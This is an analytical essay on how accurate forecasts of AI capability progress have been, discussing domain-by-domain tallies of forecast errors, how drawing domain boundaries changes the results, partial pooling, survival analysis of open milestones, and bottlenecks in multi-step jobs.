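He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when in log-odds it is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. If a model's log-odds of success rise by 2 each year, a score of 2% becomes 13% after one year, 53% after two and 89% after three. Someone who assumed that the first year's gain of 11 points would repeat would predict only 24% after two years. This problem affects every benchmark on which scores start near zero, as designers of new benchmarks usually intend.

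Near the top of the curve, the risk is overestimating progress. SWE-bench Verified stood at about 72% after o3 arrived, and respondents who expected it to keep climbing steeply guessed too high. Some of the apparent differences between domains may therefore reflect how far along the curve each benchmark was. FrontierMath doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since it started low and the median forecast was almost perfect.

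Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimated that what company leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

The scenario *AI 2027*, whose writers expected very fast progress, also overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At those rates, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 to 18 months. As Todd points out, the scenario described what its writers thought was the single most likely course of events, and they expected the median outcome to come later, so they expected some of the shortfall.

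The same person can also overestimate AI progress at one time and underestimate it at another. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, was in retrospect too bullish on most of the benchmarks for 2025, and then too cautious about software in 2026.

### The record by domain

In the table, "up" marks an upward surprise and "down" a downward one.

| Domain | Forecasters | Forecast made | Sign |
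|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | AI researchers | 2016 to 2024 | Up, by 11 to 40 years |
| FrontierMath | AI Digest respondents | 2024–25, for 2025 | About zero |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 2025, for 2026 | Up, by at least 62 points |
| Answering open-ended questions | AI researchers | 2016, for 2026 | Up, by 4 years |
| Simple programming | AI researchers | 2016, for 2026 | Up, by 5 years |
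| Competitive programming | Todd | 2025, for 2026 | Up, by at least 30 points |
| Fixing real software | AI Digest respondents | 2024–25, for 2025 | Down, by 7 points |
| Hacking competitions | AI Digest respondents | 2024–25, for 2025 | Up, by 20 points |
| Using a computer | AI Digest respondents | 2024–25, for 2025 | Up, by 13 points |
| Video games | AI researchers | 2016, for 2020–21 | Down, perhaps for lack of trying |
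| Folding laundry | AI researchers | 2016, for 2021 | Down, by more than 5 years |
| Several measures combined | Lifland and Kokotajlo | 2025, for 2025 | Down, at 65% to 75% of the pace |

Forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI's ability to program, depending on who made them and when. A count by domain that listed programming only as "underestimated" would miss this.

Apart from those by company leaders and *AI 2027*, nearly all the recent forecasting errors were underestimates. Experts and ordinary forecasters guessed too low on mathematics, competitive programming, hacking and computer use. The one clear exception was a small overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. Almost any weighting of these domains would therefore show that these forecasters have underestimated AI since 2022.

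But all those domains involve work on a computer, and nearly all the benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Epoch AI points out that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate strongly with scores on the other three AI Digest benchmarks, so the five results provide much less evidence than five independent results would. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about whether AI's gains in reasoning will extend beyond mathematics and programming. If those gains don't extend further, the run of upward surprises is weak evidence about progress in other domains.

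The recent forecasts rarely cover the domains where AI would be most likely to fall short of expectations, such as housework, careful looking and self-driving cars. Some of AI's worst results are on benchmarks that didn't exist a year or two earlier, so nobody could have forecast the scores. ActiveVision, the set of picture puzzles on which GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, appeared only in July 2026, and Humanity's First Exam in November. Researchers built both around tasks that models were already getting wrong. Someone may well have expected AI to count coffee mugs perfectly by now, but that expectation wasn't recorded as a forecast for a benchmark.

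Forecasters choose questions on which they expect something to happen, and in recent years those have mostly been about mathematics and code. Forecasts in the domains they left out would not necessarily all have been too high. In March, when the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a forecast of the autumn score would very likely have been too low.

The broad expert surveys do cover physical tasks, but most of those forecasts haven't come due. After Alexander's count in 2023, 23 of the milestones in the 2022 survey remained open. By December 2026, only two of them, Angry Birds and StarCraft, had passed their median dates. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave folding laundry a better-than-even chance of being feasible within ten years, so that forecast can't be late until 2033. The 2022 survey can be tested sooner, because 13 of its open milestones, including folding laundry and assembling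 any Lego set, have a median date of 2027.

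## How to draw the domains and what a count by domain cannot settle

Counting surprises by domain avoids weighting the domains, but someone still has to decide what a domain is. In the invented example with five tasks, AI was early at three (theorem proving, coding and essays) and late at two (a video game and laundry). Laundry could just as well be counted as three tasks (washing, folding and ironing). If AI was seven years late at each, the count becomes three early and four late, although nothing about AI or the forecasts has changed. The average error falls from +3 years to almost zero.

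Splitting laundry into three domains triples its weight in the count, so drawing the boundaries between domains also sets their weights. These weights are easier to miss than explicit ones because a list of domains looks like a description of the world rather than a choice.

### Lists that people use

People who draw up lists of domains disagree about how to do it. Epoch AI divided the work of a leading AI company's researchers into six categories and then into more than sixty tasks, so a tally of surprises in AI research could have six rows or more than sixty. Some benchmarks meant to cover the whole economy choose domains by their share of GDP or from O\*NET, the US catalogue of occupations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call that a mistake. Their benchmark covers eleven domains where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design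 and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

Leaving domains out can matter more than splitting them. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tries to place people and models on one scale of difficulty. Its main analysis excludes 8 of 38 benchmarks because they were easy for people and hard for AI, and an appendix reports the full results. That was reasonable for that purpose, but applying the same filter to a count of surprises would remove many of the domains where AI is most likely to fall short.

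The way a question divides up work can also change the forecasts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked about full automation in two ways. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 when the question was about machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2110 when it was about every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two end points are nearly the same. If machines reached both in 2047, the first forecast would be exactly right and the second would be 63 years too late.

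Making every task its own domain might avoid the problem, since nobody would want to split the domains further, but forecasters could then learn little from their mistakes. Most milestones happen only once, so most domains would never have a second forecast to improve, and a mistake about folding shirts would teach a forecaster nothing about folding towels.

### What makes a division usable

No way of dividing tasks into domains is correct in itself, but some are much more useful than others. The most important requirement is to fix the list of domains before anyone knows the results. Otherwise, someone who wants to show that people overestimated AI can split laundry into three domains, and someone who wants to show the opposite can split coding.

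Each forecast also needs a fixed rule for settling it. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as floor plans and advertisements, at least as well as the professional a client paid. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges passed 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects, while an automated judge passed 17.9%. A forecast of 10% would have been too high or too low depending on which verdicts were used.

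New versions of a benchmark cause similar trouble. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems on two versions of METR's time-horizon test. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. An eightfold rise on the old version would therefore be about twelvefold on the new one, and someone who had correctly predicted the eightfold rise would seem to have underestimated AI. The 2.3 estimate is rough because it is based on only seven systems, and the true value could be anywhere between 2.0 and 2.6.

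A domain should also group forecasts with similar errors, so that one error helps to predict the next. A familiar name like "robotics" doesn't guarantee this. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) rates systems that control robots by their odds of outscoring one another on the same benchmark. In the year to August 2026, the leader's odds rose 2.4-fold overall but didn't measurably improve on tasks that need precision. In the next three months, they rose more than ninefold overall and 21-fold on precision tasks. A forecaster who treated robotics as one domain would have overestimated progress on precision tasks in the first period and underestimated it in the second.

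Forecasts can also be grouped by task length, but length doesn't track difficulty in every domain. In software, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, models were no less successful on longer projects. They could finish some coding or digital art that takes a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which can be quick for a skilled professional. A forecaster who has learned how fast the time horizon grows in software shouldn't assume the same holds for freelance work in general.

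Narrow domains tend to have similar errors, but they rarely have enough settled forecasts. Counting the forecasts can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when someone estimates their average. Six forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. Costa audited the public record that people use to forecast AI progress and found that 52 of its 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results are valuable, but they share tasks and methods, so a flaw in the programme could push all of them in the same direction.

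How finely to divide the domains also depends on what the count is for. A ministry planning courses for electricians needs to know how accurate forecasts have been about AI's ability to handle objects in unfamiliar buildings, but it can combine algebra with geometry. A mathematics department would separate algebra from geometry and could group all physical tasks together.

### Partial pooling

Broad domains have plenty of data but mix unlike tasks, and narrow domains have the opposite problem. Statisticians often handle this trade-off with partial pooling, which estimates each domain's typical error partly from its own record and partly from everyone else's. If domain i has nᵢ settled forecasts with an average error of ēᵢ, and the overall mean error is m, the estimate is

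$$\hat e_i=\frac{n_i}{n_i+k}\,\bar e_i+\frac{k}{n_i+k}\,m$$

The constant k is the number of forecasts a domain needs before its own record gets half the weight. Suppose a domain has three settled forecasts that average +6 years, the overall mean is +2 and k is 3. Each part gets half the weight, so the estimate is +4 years. The estimate moves towards +6 as the domain's record grows:

| Settled forecasts averaging +6 | Weight on the domain's own record | Estimate |
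|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +2.0 years |
| 1 | 25% | +3.0 years |
| 3 | 50% | +4.0 years |
| 12 | 80% | +5.2 years |
| 30 | 91% | +5.6 years |

We can also estimate k from the data. In the standard model, k is σ²/τ², where σ is the standard deviation of individual errors within a domain and τ is the standard deviation of the domains' true averages. If σ is 5.2 years and τ is 3 years, k is about 3. The more the domains' true averages differ, the smaller k is, and the more each domain's estimate depends on its own record rather than the overall mean.

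Partial pooling therefore keeps both the common error and the domain error. In the example, the common error is +2 and the domain's record suggests a domain error of +4. Three forecasts are little evidence for so large a difference, so pooling halves it to +2, which brings the total estimate to +4. A count by domain ignores what the domains have in common because it sets k to zero, and a single overall verdict, which makes k infinite, ignores how they differ.

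If the same forecasters expect another milestone in that domain in 2040, an estimated error of +4 years suggests correcting the forecast to 2036. This works only if they haven't already adjusted for their past errors and the new forecast covers about as many years as the old ones. A milestone expected in three years, for example, can't arrive four years early. When forecasts cover very different numbers of years, it is better to pool the logarithms of the ratios of forecast to actual waits.

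How much to pool domains depends on how closely they are correlated, and for robots the evidence changed within a few weeks. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding scores and skill at controlling robots. This supports pooling the two, at least for models that control robots by writing code. It also extends the evidence for a general capability factor to a domain that Epoch AI's index mostly leaves out. But in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points above what its coding skill predicted, which made its odds of beating a rival about nine times higher than expected. Playground suggests that developers have started training models specifically for robots, though its results can't confirm this. A value of k estimated in September would have pulled the forecast for robots much too close to the one for code.

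Pooling doesn't remove the boundary problem either. In the five-task example, each task has one forecast. With k = 3, laundry's estimated error is a quarter of −7 plus three quarters of the overall mean of +3, or +0.5 years. If washing, folding and ironing become separate domains, the overall mean falls to +0.14 and the estimate for each chore becomes −1.6 years, so the correction to the next laundry forecast changes sign.

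If the three chores were late for the same reason, they are worth one independent forecast under the formula for correlated errors. Keeping them in a single household domain and counting them as one gives +0.5 again. This still requires a judgement about why the chores were late, but evidence can support or undermine that judgement.

### Milestones still open

A forecast's exact error is known only once AI reaches the milestone, so an average of the known errors over-represents milestones reached early. Suppose forecasters expected AI to take ten years to master each of 20 household chores. Five years later, AI has mastered two of them, one after two years and one after four. These came eight and six years early, for an average error of +7 years. That average leaves out the 18 chores AI hasn't yet mastered, which are also evidence of how accurate the forecasts were.

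To use that evidence, one has to know the chance each forecast gave AI of succeeding by now. Suppose "ten years" meant a 50% chance within ten years, with the same chance each year until AI mastered the chore. AI then had a 29% chance of mastering each chore within five years, so it should have mastered about six of the 20. If the forecasts were right and the chores independent, AI had only a 4% chance of mastering two or fewer. The forecasters probably overestimated AI, even though every known error is positive.

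The same assumption gives an estimate of how far off they were. The waits for the two mastered chores total six years, and the waits so far for the 18 open ones total 90. Two successes in 96 years is one per 48 years of waiting, which implies a median wait of about 33 years instead of ten.

This is a simple case of survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Let Fᵢ(t) be the forecast probability that AI reaches milestone i by time t, fᵢ(t) the corresponding probability density, and T the present. The likelihood of the whole record, if the milestones are independent, is

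$$L=\prod_{\text{reached}} f_i(t_i)\ \prod_{\text{open}}\bigl(1-F_i(T)\bigr)$$

A reached milestone contributes the forecast's probability density at the date it arrived, and an open one contributes the forecast chance that it would still be open. An analyst can multiply all the forecast waits in a domain by a common factor and find the factor that makes L largest. For the chores, that factor is about 3.3. The analyst can then pool the logarithms of these factors across domains, giving less weight to domains where few milestones have been reached.

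An easier method is to count only the milestones whose forecast dates have passed. Each of those is definitely early or late, and the selection doesn't depend on the outcome. But this method would leave the surveyed researchers' forecast of publishable theorems in 2066 unscored for another forty years.

Survival analysis needs probabilities for several dates, not just a median. The surveys of AI researchers collected three points from each respondent, each pairing a year with a probability, but the curves that earlier analysts fitted couldn't always pass through all three. In one case Adamczewski shows, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put that chance at 99.98%. Adamczewski's more flexible curves match every answer. Using them made little difference to the combined forecasts, but it could greatly change the score of an individual who left room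 for a long delay.

### Jobs that need several abilities at once

Some milestones, such as the O-ring jobs that one bad step can spoil, don't belong to any single domain. Suppose such a job has five steps, and AI succeeds 99% of the time at each of the first four and 30% of the time at the fifth. If failures are independent, it completes the whole job 29% of the time. Improving the fifth step to 95% would raise the completion rate to 91%, while perfecting the other four would raise it only to 30%.

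If a job requires five abilities and AI is strong in only four, someone who tracks those four will expect AI to take over the job soon, and will be wrong for as long as the fifth lags behind. During that time, AI's ability to do the job will seem to have been overestimated. Once the fifth ability improves enough, AI will suddenly be able to do the whole job, which will surprise anyone who had concluded from the delay that it couldn't.

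AI's performance on a job can also improve abruptly even when no single step is obviously the weak one. If a job has 20 steps, AI completes it 12% of the time when it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%.

Forecasters can be right on average about when AI will gain each ability a job requires and still be wrong about when it will do the whole job. Suppose they expect all five abilities a job requires to arrive in 2030, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. On average, the last ability arrives about three and a half years late. A forecast that AI will do the whole job in 2030 will therefore tend to overestimate AI, even though the tally for each domain shows no bias. If the errors are entirely shared, the abilities arrive together and there is no extra delay.

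Ethan Mollick, who helped to coin the phrase "jagged frontier", described the pattern in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* in December 2025 and called the weak steps bottlenecks. For over a year, language models had been good at summarising a book for a presentation, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro then became good enough to draw each slide as a single picture, and the presentations improved suddenly, though users still couldn't edit the pictures. A tally that put presentations under "language" would not have shown that image generation was the bottleneck.

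Mollick also explains why bottlenecks can clear suddenly, using an idea from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that progress in electrical systems often stalled on one problem, which he called a reverse salient. Developers concentrate on such problems because solving one is worth so much, and Mollick thinks AI companies did this with mathematics. If so, slow past progress in a domain is a poor guide to its future progress once the domain becomes the main obstacle to something valuable. Robots' precision, which didn't improve for a year and then improved sharply, would fit this account if Playground is right that developers have started to train for it.

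Some bottlenecks have causes other than a lack of ability. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1, with suitable support, took two days to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence on medical questions. People would have needed about 12 years of labour. The system was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These gaps caused fewer than 1% of the errors, yet a person still had to deal with them. An email account would have fixed part of the problem, so it would be odd to count this as a sign that AI is less capable than expected. Clinical trials are a clearer case, since they would still take years even if AI could design every drug perfectly.

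Some people expect this unevenness to matter less over time. Mollick discusses a drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which AI's abilities grow so fast that even the weakest soon exceed people's, so any bottleneck is temporary. Mollick replies that some weaknesses, such as models' inability to learn permanently from new experience, may be much harder to fix than researchers expect.

### Tests on whole pieces of work

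Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the 11 tasks in the October 2026 round, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. Yet a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

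In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could generate, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It could run the experiment and write up the results, but it presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models, a mistake that better writing would only have made more convincing.

In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where Fable had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Someone who knew only their index scores would have expected similar work from them. Whether a model is good enough also depends on the standard. Two Claude models matched a contractor at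 analysing a data centre, which might be enough for a company that would otherwise have hired one.

The answer "none" leaves out some progress. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that AI has mastered hides its successes, just as ignoring open milestones hides its failures. If Epoch AI always removes such tasks, the test will show only failures until no tasks remain. A fair record would keep the chart task on the list and mark it as done.

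AI research shows a similar gap between the parts and the whole. Models can already write the software, build datasets and tune a system towards a given target. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave models a whole project, which was to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is one project compared with one successful paper, and many human researchers would also have failed to match it.

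On the Remote Labor Index, progress has been fast but less abrupt. The best system completed 2.5% of projects acceptably when the index came out, and the best system completed 15.8% within eight months. Part of the rise came from a better setup, in which a second agent criticises the work and the first revises it. The average can rise gradually while individual jobs change suddenly, because jobs have different bottlenecks and AI overcomes them at different times. An animator may get no useful help from AI for years and then a great deal within months, while the index rises steadily.

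Finding the bottleneck in advance may also be getting harder. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts, which makes its weaknesses harder to describe. However, the miscounted coffee mugs in Humanity's First Exam, published two weeks later, suggest that simple errors persist, at least in vision.

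A job that combines several abilities needs its own row in any tally, with a forecast for the whole job and a note of which step failed. If presentation software fails on images, that is evidence about image generation, not about writing. Once the images improve, the next forecast should give little weight to the earlier failures, however many there were.
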